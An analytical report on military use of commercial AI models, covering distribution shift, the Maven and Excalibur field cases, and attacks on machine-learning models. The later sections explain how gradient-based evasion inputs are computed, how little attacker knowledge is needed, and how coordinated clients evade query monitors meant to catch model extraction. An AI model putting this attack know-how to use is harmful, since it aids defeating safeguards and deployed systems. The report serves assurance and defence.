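# Commercial AI Risk Practices in Adversarial, High-Stakes Deployment

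## What commercial AI assurance does and what it assumes

Assurance means establishing justified confidence that a system will behave acceptably in its intended use. Most companies that sell artificial intelligence test a model on data similar to what customers will give it, release it in stages, watch for failures and ship corrections. These practices suit products such as writing assistants and chatbots, where a mistake usually wastes a few minutes of someone's time.

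The United States military now uses the same companies' models, some for paperwork and some to help choose targets. Military systems often operate in a contested environment, where an adversary can influence the system's inputs, data, communications or supply chain. An adversary is any party that deliberately acts to make the system fail or to exploit it. Failures in such an environment can also kill people. Whether commercial assurance practices justify confidence in the models for military use depends on what those practices establish.

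### The commercial cycle

A vendor begins with held-out tests. Engineers set aside part of their data before training, then measure the trained model's error rate on that part. The result is a fair estimate of the error rate in use as long as the set-aside examples resemble what customers will supply. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes this condition in its guidance, stating that accuracy figures should always come with realistic test sets "representative of conditions of expected use".

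The next step is red teaming, in which staff and hired outsiders try to make the model do something it should not. Commercial practice therefore does consider adversaries, but red teaming only gives the vendor a list of the attacks that a friendly team found in the time it had.

Release then happens in stages. OpenAI's safety page lists red teaming and tests for dangerous capabilities, followed by alpha and beta versions, general availability and user feedback. The company also released its language model GPT-2 gradually in 2019, starting with a smaller version because it feared that people would use the full one to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. OpenAI now cites that decision as an example of "outsized caution". Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, disagrees. The Decoder reports his view that the gradual release already followed the philosophy OpenAI now professes,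 which it calls iterative deployment. In the company's statement of that philosophy, quoted in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one while people use it.

After release, the vendor monitors the model through logs, user complaints and incident reports. Monitoring is less mature than its importance warrants. After NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops and reviewed the literature in 2025, NIST (2026) reported gaps, open questions and repeated calls for guidance on methods as basic as incident monitoring. When monitoring reveals a fault, the vendor retrains the model, adds a filter or changes the model's standing instructions. The vendor usually runs the model on servers it controls, and customers reach it over a network, so one repair reaches every customer at once and the vendor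 can withdraw a bad version within minutes.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one full cycle of iterative deployment. The company released a model built for long-running tasks for limited internal use and found failures that its pre-release evaluations had not captured. It paused access, built new evaluations from those failures, began monitoring the model's whole course of action, gave users more control, and then restored limited access. OpenAI concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". That seems fair, though the process went well partly because the users were insiders and OpenAI could cut off access itself.

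Most of these steps appear in general form in NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), a voluntary guide that the agency describes as "non-sector-specific, and use-case agnostic". The guide sorts the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under its core tables, organisations should test systems before deployment and regularly in operation, and demonstrate performance "for conditions similar to deployment setting(s)". They should record how far the results generalise beyond the conditions of development, evaluate security, and show that the system can fail safely when it goes past the limits of its knowledge. They should also have contingency plans for failures in high-risk third-party AI systems. *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, the privacy group EPIC's extract of practical instructions from NIST's companion playbook, includes advice to document every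 difference between the measurement setting and the deployment environment. NIST therefore addresses the gap between test and use, but leaves each organisation to decide how much risk from that gap to accept.

Version 1.0 of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, published in January 2023, is still the current edition. On the framework's web page, NIST notes that a revision is under way and lists two adaptations to particular settings: a July 2024 profile for generative AI and an April 2026 concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure. Neither is a military profile, but the concept note, *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), is closest to this report's subject. It proposes tailoring the general framework for high-stakes operators. It lists a "heightened need for adversarial robustness in all lifecycle stages" alongside demands for deterministic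 behaviour and fail-safe operation, so NIST's own staff expect general-purpose practice to need additions when the stakes are higher.

### The assurance case and the argument against carrying it over

Testing and evaluation means gathering evidence about a system's behaviour and judging it against stated criteria. The decision to use the system is separate, because whoever makes it must also weigh operational need, cost and schedule, and is usually outside the test organisation (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026, *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*). A commander might reasonably field a system with mediocre test results if the alternative is worse.

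An assurance case consists of a claim about a system, the evidence for it, and the argument that connects the two. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), most of whose authors worked in the US Defense Department's AI office, gives the top-level claim a standard form: within its defined scope, and for its whole life, the system will do what its owners intend without adding unacceptable risk. The scope limits the claim to an operating envelope, the stated conditions and tasks for which somebody has shown the system to be fit. The case does not cover use outside that envelope.

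Richard and colleagues argue that test evidence supports a claim about a fielded system only so far as the version tested, the test conditions, the sampled points and the chosen measures each match operational reality. A programme can therefore complete every required test and still have no good ground for predicting behaviour in the field, even without an adversary. They study AI agents, which pursue goals over many steps with tools and memory. An agent that accumulates memory is a different test article from one week to the next even if nobody has updated it. After reviewing 240 documented testing practices, they conclude that the record does not support broad claims about how such systems behave as a whole, although narrower claims, such as those about a bounded mission, can still be supported.

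Add an enemy, and the case against relying on commercial evidence in war takes this form:

1. Test evidence supports a claim about a system in use only if the test conditions correspond to the conditions of use.
2. Commercial practice relies on three assumptions for that correspondence: benign data, tolerable and instructive failure, and vendor-managed updates.
3. Contested, high-stakes use breaks those assumptions.

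It would follow that the commercial cycle does not, by itself, justify confidence in contested, high-stakes use.

Data is benign if nobody chose the training examples, the test inputs or the inputs in service to make the model fail. Customers may be careless and their habits may drift, but they are not trying to find the model's weak points. Failure is tolerable if users can withstand the mistakes that get through, and instructive if the vendor sees those mistakes, understands them and can stop them from recurring. Commercial assurance also assumes that the vendor can update the model on its own schedule, that the update reaches every user, and that the new version suits each user's purposes at least as well as the old one.

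Benign data makes it plausible that testing matches use on the day of release. Vendors know the match is never complete. After release, they rely on failures that show what needs fixing, and on quick updates, to close the remaining gap. This is why they can responsibly release a chatbot after only a few weeks of testing.

Hardly anyone disputes premise 1. Premise 2 is a little oversimplified, since red teaming already goes beyond benign data. Most of the disagreement is about premise 3, which is an empirical claim. One of the assumptions may still hold on a given battlefield, and staged release or monitoring may be useful in war even if neither is sufficient on its own. The conclusion is also modest, since it allows that a commercial model may be fit for a military task and only requires that someone show this by other means.

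Assurance takes time, and delay carries risks. Kapusta and colleagues write that uncertainty about testing and assurance has itself slowed adoption, and that the Defense Department must field AI faster than it has in the past to stay competitive. They want explicit assurance cases partly to speed up adoption. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, has a similar concern about missing evidence but calls for a moratorium on military AI until sufficient assurances exist.

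### Average-case and worst-case error

Average-case error is the error rate on inputs as they usually occur, while worst-case error is the error rate when an adversary picks from the inputs available to it. A single system can have a very low average-case error and a very high worst-case error.

Take an invented detector that looks for vehicles in drone footage. It is 99% accurate, and all its errors fall in 1% of conditions: it misses every vehicle that has wet camouflage netting over the engine and finds all the rest. Write p(c) for how often a condition c occurs, e(c) for the error rate in that condition, and R for the set of conditions that the adversary can bring about. Then:

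- average-case error = the sum of p(c) × e(c) over all conditions = 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01
- worst-case error = the largest e(c) for any c in R = 1, if R includes wet netting

An enemy who can always create that condition defeats the detector every time, even though the 99% in the test report was accurate. Even if crews deliberately put nets over only a tenth of their vehicles, and the rest appear in the usual mix, the error rate becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109, almost eleven times the tested figure. A bigger test of the same kind would not have helped, because ten times as many ordinary images would only give a more precise estimate of the same 1%.

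A rival detector might err at random 5% of the time in every condition. Its average error would be five times the first detector's, but its error against crews with netting would be one-twentieth as high, because nothing the crews do can push it above 5%. A buyer who ranks the two on representative data will pick the wrong one for this war.

If R includes everything physically possible, almost any detector has a worst-case error close to 1, because the crews could, for example, park in a tunnel. The worst-case error then no longer separates good detectors from bad ones, so a useful worst-case claim has to specify the adversary. NIST (2026) does this in a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI, published on November 9 and open for comment until December 18, which classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things. Knowledge matters in the example too, because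 the enemy has to find out about the netting, and a weakness that nobody discovers does no more harm than the average error suggests.

### Adversaries and high stakes are separate problems

Kapusta and colleagues follow a US military safety standard in defining risk as a combination of the severity and probability of a mishap. High stakes raise the severity. An adversary makes estimates of the probability unreliable, because frequencies measured under ordinary conditions are a poor guide when someone is choosing the conditions. High stakes and adversaries can each occur without the other.

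| | Failure is cheap | Failure can kill or injure |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no adversary | Office chatbot. All three assumptions roughly hold. | Medical device. Data are benign, but failure is not tolerable and each update needs fresh validation. |
| Active adversary | Spam filter. Data are hostile, but failures are cheap and fast vendor updates help. | Target identification. All three assumptions are in doubt. |

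Commercial practice can work even against an adversary, as spam filters show. Spammers rewrite their messages to get past the filter, and some succeed. The recipient deletes the message and may report it, which gives the vendor a new training example the same day. The assumption that data is benign is false here, but the cycle of reporting and retraining still works tolerably well.

A tumour does not adapt to evade a scanner, but a medical device manufacturer cannot wait for patient deaths to reveal its product's faults, so it has to do far more of the work of finding them before release. Medicine has an established discipline for this. Kapusta and colleagues point to ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, which covers software, and to a companion guide for devices that use machine learning.

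Careful trials on representative cases work in medicine because no adversary chooses the cases. Failing often and patching quickly works for spam filters because each failure does little harm. Neither approach transfers directly to target identification, where an opponent chooses the cases and a failure may kill civilians or soldiers.

Adversaries and high stakes also undermine different assumptions. With an adversary present, data can no longer be assumed benign. Failures become less instructive, because the adversary can hide its successes or change its method after each repair. High stakes make failure intolerable, whoever caused it. They also make unannounced updates hard to accept, because evidence about the old version may not hold for the new one; Kapusta and colleagues call for revalidation at intervals and whenever events require it. An adversary can disrupt updates too, if it can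 jam the connection or tamper with the supply chain.

Organisations that assign security and safety to separate departments can miss risks that arise from the interaction between the two. Kapusta and colleagues sketch a case in which two groups each approve the part they examined. A penetration-testing team looks for familiar software flaws but never examines whether slightly altered inputs could make the model misclassify them. A safety board confirms that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable but does not consider that a malicious sensor feed could send it into an unsafe manoeuvre.

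The table's last cell includes more than war. Power grids also have adversaries, and *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) argues that AI adoption in US critical infrastructure is outrunning the ability to safeguard against the risks. Some military uses belong in other cells. Because the table classifies uses, the same model can fall into two cells at once. The AI Now Institute similarly insists that assessments address specific uses and contexts, and it notes that commercial models differ little from those in military applications.

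### How commercial models entered military use

In December 2025 the Defense Department unveiled GenAI.mil, a portal meant to give more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial models. It started with Google's Gemini and added OpenAI's ChatGPT and Starshield AI's Grok on August 31, 2026. All three are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). ChatGPT was approved after months of security testing and is used there largely for planning, policy, logistics and administration (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*), so most of its work is close to that of an office chatbot. In the 2026 campaign against Iran, US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through the software company Palantir's Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise targets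 (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*). On May 1, 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on Claude's use, the department raised the number of frontier AI vendors authorised on its highest-classification networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry think many of the barriers the Pentagon has removed should have gone long ago, but they find that it has not expanded its evaluation infrastructure, workforce or legal capacity to match the larger number of vendors. In June the department launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents that scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. Richard and colleagues quote its promise of "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". The official who spoke to Vincent in August emphasised speed, saying the department means to deploy "capabilities faster than our adversaries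 can adapt".

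## Battlefield conditions that differ from test data

A model can pass all its vendor's tests and still fail in war because battlefield conditions differ from the test data. Distribution shift is a difference between the data engineers used to train and test a model and the data it receives in use. It is the most common way the assumption of benign data fails. An enemy can cause distribution shift without tampering with the model, and weather alone can sometimes cause it too.

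### What can change

A detector receives an image, x, and has to give the right label, y, such as "tank" or "truck". A tank covered in snow is still a tank, but the picture has little in common with pictures of tanks in a desert. Statisticians call this covariate shift, which means that p(x), the distribution of images, changes, but p(y|x), the probability of each label given the image, does not.

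Class frequencies can also change, even if every tank and truck looks as it did in testing. Suppose a detector correctly flags 95% of tanks and wrongly flags 2% of other vehicles. In the test set, one vehicle in five is a tank. Of every 1,000 vehicles, the detector correctly flags 190 and wrongly flags 16, so 92% of its alerts are right. An army then uses it over a road full of refugees, where one vehicle in 100 is a tank. Of every 10,000 vehicles, it correctly flags 95 and wrongly flags 198, so about two-thirds of its alerts are false. Overall accuracy still rises slightly, from 97.4% to 98%, so monitoring accuracy alone would not reveal the problem.

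Finally, the correct label for the same image can change. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* describes a late 2020 exercise in which soldiers of the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps and a force of Marines used commercial satellite imagery and an algorithm to find an inflatable tank standing in the open at a base in North Carolina. Finding it was a success in the exercise, but in a war an inflatable tank is a decoy, and the same detection would direct a missile at the wrong target. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024), a set of university notes on reusing models in new settings, calls this change in p(y|x), the probability of a label given an image, posterior drift. The error bound in the notes has separate terms for posterior drift and covariate shift, so the errors they cause can add up.

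### Weather and enemies

Much distribution shift happens without anyone trying to cause it. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, gives several examples: training data with no below-freezing weather, dirt on a sensor, slow changes in a landscape, and an update to the sensor's software. A move to new terrain or a new model of truck also causes it.

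An adversary can also cause distribution shift on purpose. Camouflage changes the inputs a model receives, and decoys mean that something that looks like a target may not be one. Jamming corrupts or removes a signal. New tactics can shift the data in many other ways, such as when an army moves its ammunition in civilian vans. An adversary can also compute patterns that fool a particular model, but camouflage and decoys long predate AI and don't require such computation.

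Testers have to prepare for the two causes differently. Winter is predictable, so a team can go somewhere cold and take pictures before it arrives. An enemy, unlike the weather, picks conditions after the system is in the field and will tend to pick ones that exploit the detector's weak points, as the crews with wet netting did in the earlier example. Nobody can sample those conditions in advance, because the enemy hasn't chosen them yet and its choice depends partly on which detector it faces.

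Eight US Marines used simple tricks to evade an AI system designed to recognise people, as the defence analyst Paul Scharre recounts in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had developed the system under a programme that Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* identifies as Squad X. Its engineers had trained the system on people walking. The Marines put the robot that carried it in the middle of a traffic circle and tried to touch the robot without being detected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and another pretended to be a fir tree. The system detected none of the eight, according to passages from the book in Business Insider.

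This is an anecdote about one prototype, and a current detector would probably cope with somersaults. But the Marines could fool the prototype by guessing what its engineers hadn't filmed, without knowing how the model worked.

The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, which the National Academies quote, calls for testing in realistic operational conditions, "including potential adversary action". This is the right requirement, but testers can only include actions that someone has anticipated.

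### An upper limit on the damage

How much accuracy can a shift cost? Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit. Leaving sampling error aside, it is:

error in use ≤ test error + ½ × divergence + best joint error

or, in their notation, ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(D_S, D_T) + λ. Here h is the model, S is the setting of the tests and T is the setting of use.

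The divergence measures how different the two settings are for models of the kind in question. Any two such models disagree on some fraction of test inputs and some fraction of field inputs. Half the divergence is the largest gap between those two fractions that any pair of models can produce. The best joint error, λ, is the lowest sum of test error and field error that any single model of this kind can achieve.

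If a detector has a test error of 5%, half the divergence is 20 points, and the best joint error is 2%, the detector's error in use is at most 5 + 20 + 2 = 27%.

These numbers can illustrate the proof. Suppose the best joint model is wrong on 1% of inputs in each setting. The detector is wrong on 5% of test inputs, so it can disagree with the joint model on at most 6% of them. Moving to the field can raise that disagreement by at most 20 points, to 26%. In the field, the detector can be wrong only where it disagrees with the joint model or where the joint model is itself wrong, so its error rate there is at most 26% plus 1%, or 27%.

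The 27% figure is an upper bound on the detector's error in the field, more than five times the 5% measured in the test. The real error might be 6%, or even lower than in the test, but a buyer who has only the 5% from the test report can't rule out 27%.

To estimate the divergence, Ben-David and colleagues mix inputs from the two settings and train a classifier to tell which setting each came from. The more accurate the classifier, the further apart the settings are. Nobody has to label the tanks in the images, but the images must come from both settings. An army doesn't have images of the battlefield conditions until it has fought in that place, in that season and against that enemy. A planner can use footage from somewhere similar, but the estimate then describes the conditions in that footage, which may differ from those the army will face.

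The full theorem also has a term for sampling error, which grows with the flexibility of the class of models, as measured by a number called the VC dimension. If the VC dimension is one million, which is modest for a modern neural network, a tester would need roughly 350 billion images from each setting to reduce that term to five points. The theorem is therefore impractical for calculating a real weapon's error. It is useful because it separates the quantities that matter, only one of which normally appears in a test report.

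Decoys show why the last term, λ, matters. Suppose half of the objects that look like tanks are now decoys that the camera can't distinguish from real ones. The images are the same as before, so the divergence is zero and comparing raw footage reveals no problem. Yet a detector that labels these objects as tanks is wrong half the time. This error is reflected only in λ, because no single model can be right about those images in both settings, and estimating λ requires someone to find out which objects were real tanks.

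The theorem also treats each setting as fixed. If the enemy repaints its vehicles the week after a tester measures the divergence, the measurement is out of date.

### Accuracy outside the training data

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target recognition program. The program performed well under ideal conditions, with data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When it then received data from a different sensor, looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", Simpson said, while its confidence in its answers was 90%. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported the remarks.

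The figure is rough and comes from a general's talk, with no sample size. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test can't show which change caused the poor performance. Simpson blamed the training data and did not think the Air Force should give up on automated detection.

He was right to worry more about the program's 90% confidence than its 25% accuracy. Analysts who know that a program is usually wrong can check everything it flags, but if they use the confidence score to decide what to check, they are most likely to miss wrong answers with high scores. The same training produces both the score and the label, so a change in conditions that makes one unreliable can easily make the other unreliable too. The National Academies concluded more generally that AI models can't reliably detect when an input is unlike their training data.

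The best-documented military case is Project Maven. The Pentagon began it in 2017 to find objects in drone video, and it grew into the Maven Smart System now used for targeting. In 2024 Bloomberg reported tests in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the XVIII Airborne Corps. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of that report, adds that Maven's training data emphasised deserts and that its success rate fell elsewhere.

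Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg journalist who wrote a book about the project, told The Wire China in 2026 that algorithms which had become good enough in the desert fell to 30% accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. In Ukraine, she said, detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The algorithms couldn't recognise objects in snow. They also couldn't distinguish working tanks from ones with their turrets blown off, so they were no use for assessing damage after a strike.

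The Americans then collected more satellite images, including pictures of the long Russian column on the road to Kyiv, and had their contractors retrain the algorithms. Some of the retraining happened overnight, Manson says in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). Scores began to recover. By May 2022, about three months into the invasion, the corps was regularly passing possible targets to the Ukrainians, and on its busiest day it passed 267, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book.

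The Maven figures come largely from one reporter's work, and "accuracy" may not mean the same thing in each. Manson says the project team had no baseline for human performance and struggled to measure its algorithms at all. Human analysts presumably do worse in snow too, so without their accuracy in the same conditions, it is hard to tell how much of the drop is specific to the algorithms.

A search tool with a low score can also be useful. Kraus reports that Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time, but that during one raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. Such a tool is valuable if an analyst checks each detection before anyone acts on it, but the same error rate would be alarming in a weapon that fires on its own.

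Even so, Maven's performance in Ukraine fell when there was least time to spare. The retraining worked because Russia left an armoured column on a road for days in view of American satellites, which a more careful enemy would not do.

### A shell that passed its jamming test

The same thing happens to weapons without machine learning. Excalibur is an American artillery shell that steers to its target using GPS and an inertial sensor. The Army fired it at a proving ground in Arizona in early 2014. *Excalibur Increment 1b M982E1* (2014), a report by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), records that the median miss was 2 metres and that the shell met its accuracy requirement of 10 metres with or without GPS jamming.

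Ukrainian gunners later fired Excalibur shells at an army with many jammers. According to a confidential Ukrainian assessment that The Washington Post obtained in 2024, more than 50% of the shells hit their targets in early 2023, but fewer than 10% did some months later. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Congress that the hit rate was 70% at first and 6% after six weeks, a statement reproduced in Isegoria's *The peak efficiency of a new weapon system* (2024). The two accounts differ on the initial hit rate and how quickly it fell, but roughly agree on the final rate.

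Jamming may not be the whole explanation. The Ukrainian assessment warned that gunners fired far fewer shells in the later period and that nobody observed where many of them landed. Some guided shells from other Western countries also became less effective even though they didn't use GPS, and the Post could not establish why. The Ukrainians may also have fired a different version from the one tested in Arizona.

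This precedent suggests that adding an adversary to the test is not enough. The shell passed the Army's test against jamming in 2014, but that result was evidence only about the jamming used on the range, and the Russians could use a different kind.

Jamming affected other weapons less. The same assessment found that nearly 90% of GBU-39s, small American bombs dropped from aircraft, hit their targets. Ukrainian officials also considered Britain's Storm Shadow missile less vulnerable, because when GPS is jammed it can still use two other navigation systems, one of which compares the ground below with a stored map.

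A drone that can recognise its target through its own camera doesn't need GPS or a radio link for the last part of its flight, so the machine-learning component makes the whole system more robust to jamming. This is one of the better arguments for putting AI on weapons. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI-enabled navigation has coincided with substantial improvements in how often drones in Ukraine complete their missions.

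The enemy can then try to fool the camera. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian weapon maker, told Air Force Times in 2026 that autonomous targeting works in "massive offensive operations, where targets are not camouflaged". Manson found that automatic target recognition had not been successful on the American drones she investigated, although she attributes much of the trouble to late software, bureaucratic infighting and the difficulty of fitting one algorithm to many kinds of drone. Few hit rates for AI guidance under these conditions are public, so it is hard to say how much an enemy in 2026 can reduce its accuracy with camouflage nets and plywood decoys.

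### Whether more data is the answer

When battlefield conditions shift without an adversary deliberately causing it, the resulting failures come largely from narrow training data, and engineers can largely fix them with more, and more varied, data. Maven's performance recovered in Ukraine once its developers had pictures from there. If the best joint error across desert and snow is only 2%, some model can do well in both, and varied data helps engineers find it.

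Ben-David and colleagues quantify this for a model trained on both a small set of labelled field data and the large old dataset. If errors on the field data have a weight of α and errors on the old data have a weight of 1 − α, the weighted error can differ from the true field error by at most (1 − α) × (½ × divergence + best joint error). With the numbers used earlier, that gap is at most 22 points when the field data has no weight and at most 11 when the two sets count equally. Giving the field data all the weight would close the gap, but a small sample is noisy, so the best weight depends on how much field data there is. On this account, the data worth having is data from the new setting, since another million desert images would do very little to improve performance in snow.

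Data that reflects battlefield conditions is hard to get. Defense One points out that developers of self-driving cars can film as many pedestrians and streetlights as they like, but pictures of Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles from every angle are much harder to collect. Some researchers fill the gap with artificial images generated from real ones, which help only to the extent that the people generating them know what the real thing will look like. Labelling is also a problem. Manson told The Wire China that the service members who first labelled images for Maven got so fed up that some scrawled expletives on them. The US agency that oversees part of the project now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

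Even a lot of relevant data may not make an algorithm accurate enough. In 2023 the United States began a large effort to collect images of Chinese ships. The resulting algorithm could recognise a Chinese destroyer well enough for a demonstration to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, but Manson reports that accuracy is still "not where anyone would want it to be". On a boat with a single camera, one drop of spray on the lens can disrupt tracking.

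*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a less obvious problem. Engineers might train a model on many kinds of terrain but test it only in temperate Europe. Each time they adjust the model to improve its test results, they fit it more closely to European conditions, and it may end up performing worse in the tropics even though it was trained on tropical images. The paper presents this mechanism as plausible but doesn't measure it. If it is right, engineers who train on varied data also need equally varied test data.

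More data helps less against an adversary, though it still has value. It shrinks the set of conditions in which a detector fails, but the enemy needs only one remaining condition that is practical to exploit. The defender benefits when evasion becomes harder. An enemy that can avoid detection only by somersaulting for 300 metres will fight less effectively. A detector that forces tank crews to spend their nights building hides, or to leave their vehicles under cover, has had a military effect even if it never finds them. But this effect is different from the detection rate in the test report, and a buyer who was promised 95% detection may not notice the change.

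### What foundation models have changed

Foundation models, which developers train on very broad data and then adapt to many tasks, are the most ambitious version of the idea that more data is enough. So far, their clearest effect on military targeting has been to make it faster. According to GZERO Media (2026), which cites Manson, the Maven Smart System could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 a day afterwards.

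The language models speed up the steps that lead to a decision. They don't do the computer vision that finds those targets, as Manson explained to Bateman. A vision algorithm that does badly in snow is therefore no better than before, and its mistakes now enter a faster process. If the share of false detections stays the same, five times the throughput means five times as many false detections, and the same number of analysts has a fifth of the time to check each detection. Manson told GZERO that the ability to cross-check is already eroding.

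Foundation models that interpret images themselves could well do better than Maven's early detectors, because their training data covers far more of the world than a few years of drone video over deserts. A model trained on millions of winter photographs, for example, should still work in snow. This broader training will probably help less with thermal or radar images of an enemy's newest equipment, which rarely appear on the public internet.

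Decoys are harder because broader training can't recover information that an image doesn't contain, though more sensors might supply it. An inflatable tank has no hot engine and sends no radio messages. Maven now takes in 179 separate feeds, so a model could compare the camera image with what other sensors detect. In the theorem's terms, this lowers the best joint error because the model receives inputs on which real and fake tanks differ. The enemy can respond by putting a heater and a transmitter in each decoy, but that makes decoys more expensive.

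Buyers have little evidence of how well current models handle battlefield conditions. Sofia and colleagues are optimistic about bringing civilian methods into defence, but write that the methods still need validation under genuinely adversarial conditions. They propose an open robustness benchmark, to follow between 2027 and 2029.

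## Inputs designed to make a model fail

An evasion attack is an input or object designed to make a trained model err. One famous example is a 3D-printed turtle whose pattern led a vision model to label it a rifle. The Marines who somersaulted past DARPA's detector had to guess what it would miss, but an attacker who has the model, or something close to it, can calculate this. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024), an earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks, separates evasion from poisoning, in which the attacker alters the data a model learns from. Evasion leaves the model unchanged, and a vendor's held-out test contains no evasion inputs unless someone adds them.

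### How an attacker finds the input

Engineers train a model by adjusting its internal numbers, θ, to reduce a loss, L, which is large when the model gives a wrong answer. An attacker leaves θ alone and adjusts the input to make the loss as large as possible:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all changes δ with size(δ) ≤ ε

Here x is the original image, y is its correct label, δ is the change and ε is the attacker's budget for that change. Without a budget the problem would be trivial, since the attacker could replace a picture of a tank with a picture of a cow. Early researchers set the budget so low that a person would not notice the change. An attacker hiding a truck is more realistically limited by the size of its roof and the colours a printer can produce.

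*Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022) frames the problem this way and describes how attackers solve it with gradients. For each pixel, the gradient gives the direction of change that raises the loss fastest. Software can follow the gradient automatically, so one attacker can produce many of these inputs.

A toy image classifier shows why tiny changes to an image can cause an error. Suppose it multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and reports a tank if the total is above zero. An image of a tank scores +2. Random noise that moves each pixel up or down by 3% of the brightness range typically shifts the total by only about 0.03, because the changes mostly cancel out. An attacker who chooses the direction for each pixel can make every change lower the total, which then falls by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 3. The score is now −1, so the classifier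 no longer reports a tank. A tester could add random noise to this image a million times without finding the error.

Adversarial training is the most direct response. Engineers put the attacker's problem inside their own:

minimise, over θ, the average over training examples of [the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with size(δ) ≤ ε]

Engineers attack the model during training, train it on the results, and repeat. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Attacker Moves Second* that this has produced real robustness only when engineers compute fresh attacks inside the training loop, and only against the kinds of change they used. A model trained on a fixed collection of old attacks quickly fails against new ones. The kinds and sizes of change engineers choose for training therefore limit the protection. For example, a model trained only on faint pixel changes has not been trained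 to handle a sticker on a roof.

### What the attacker has to know

An attacker with full access has the model's weights and can compute gradients directly. One with query access can only submit inputs and see the answers, sometimes with confidence scores. An attacker can also build a substitute model, compute an attack on it and try that attack on the original, since attacks often transfer between models.

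In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) at RAND, an American research organisation, measured how much each piece of knowledge helps an attacker. They trained a small classifier on a standard set of images of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, then attacked it under five different assumptions about what the attacker knew.

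| What the attacker has | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 73% |
| Own data, wrong guess at the model's design | 18% |
| Own data, correct design | 15% |
| Defender's data, wrong design | 16% |
| Defender's data, correct design | 10% |
| The model itself | 8% |

Complete secrecy saved the defender only ten of a possible 65 points. Random guessing among the ten classes would score 10%, so even the least informed attacker reduced the classifier to not much better than chance. The classifier was weak and the attackers altered the images digitally, so the exact numbers won't apply to a military system. Zhang and colleagues urge the Pentagon to repeat the exercise on models it uses.

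One defence against theft splits the training data into three, trains a model on each part, and keeps two models in reserve in case someone steals the first. But each model has less data to learn from. Under the attack that left the original classifier at 18%, these models scored only 10% to 12%.

Vendors of closed models keep the weights secret, which should deny attackers full access. Copying a model weakens this protection because an attacker can rehearse offline on a good enough replica, as often as necessary, without the vendor seeing the failed attempts. Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *AI Model Extraction Attacks*, tested a defence that monitors each client's queries for signs of copying. It flagged 46% of the queries from a single attacker but none when 400 coordinated clients shared the work. Pooling the queries of all clients raised detection to 83%. After the attackers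 adapted again, about 99 of every 100 alarms were false. The target model only read handwritten digits, and this was one defence among several, but a state could easily coordinate 400 clients.

Companies already imitate each other's models. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) describes distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one, even if the better model is closed. A 2023 Stanford project reproduced much of a stronger model's behaviour for $600. Elbaum worries that Chinese companies will catch up with American ones. A model that imitates another's abilities may not fail on all the same inputs, but in the RAND experiment a rough substitute was nearly as useful to the attacker as the original.

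The military can restrict who queries its own systems, as the National Academies recommend the Air Force do, but not who queries the public version of the same product. An adversary can pay for access to the public version and practice making it fail. How useful that practice is depends on how similar the two versions are, which outsiders generally can't check.

### A guarantee and what it covers

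Testing against known attacks can't rule out an unknown one. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) offers a mathematical guarantee for a limited set of changes to an image. Its method, which works with any classifier, adds random noise to many copies of the image, has the classifier label each one, and returns the most common label.

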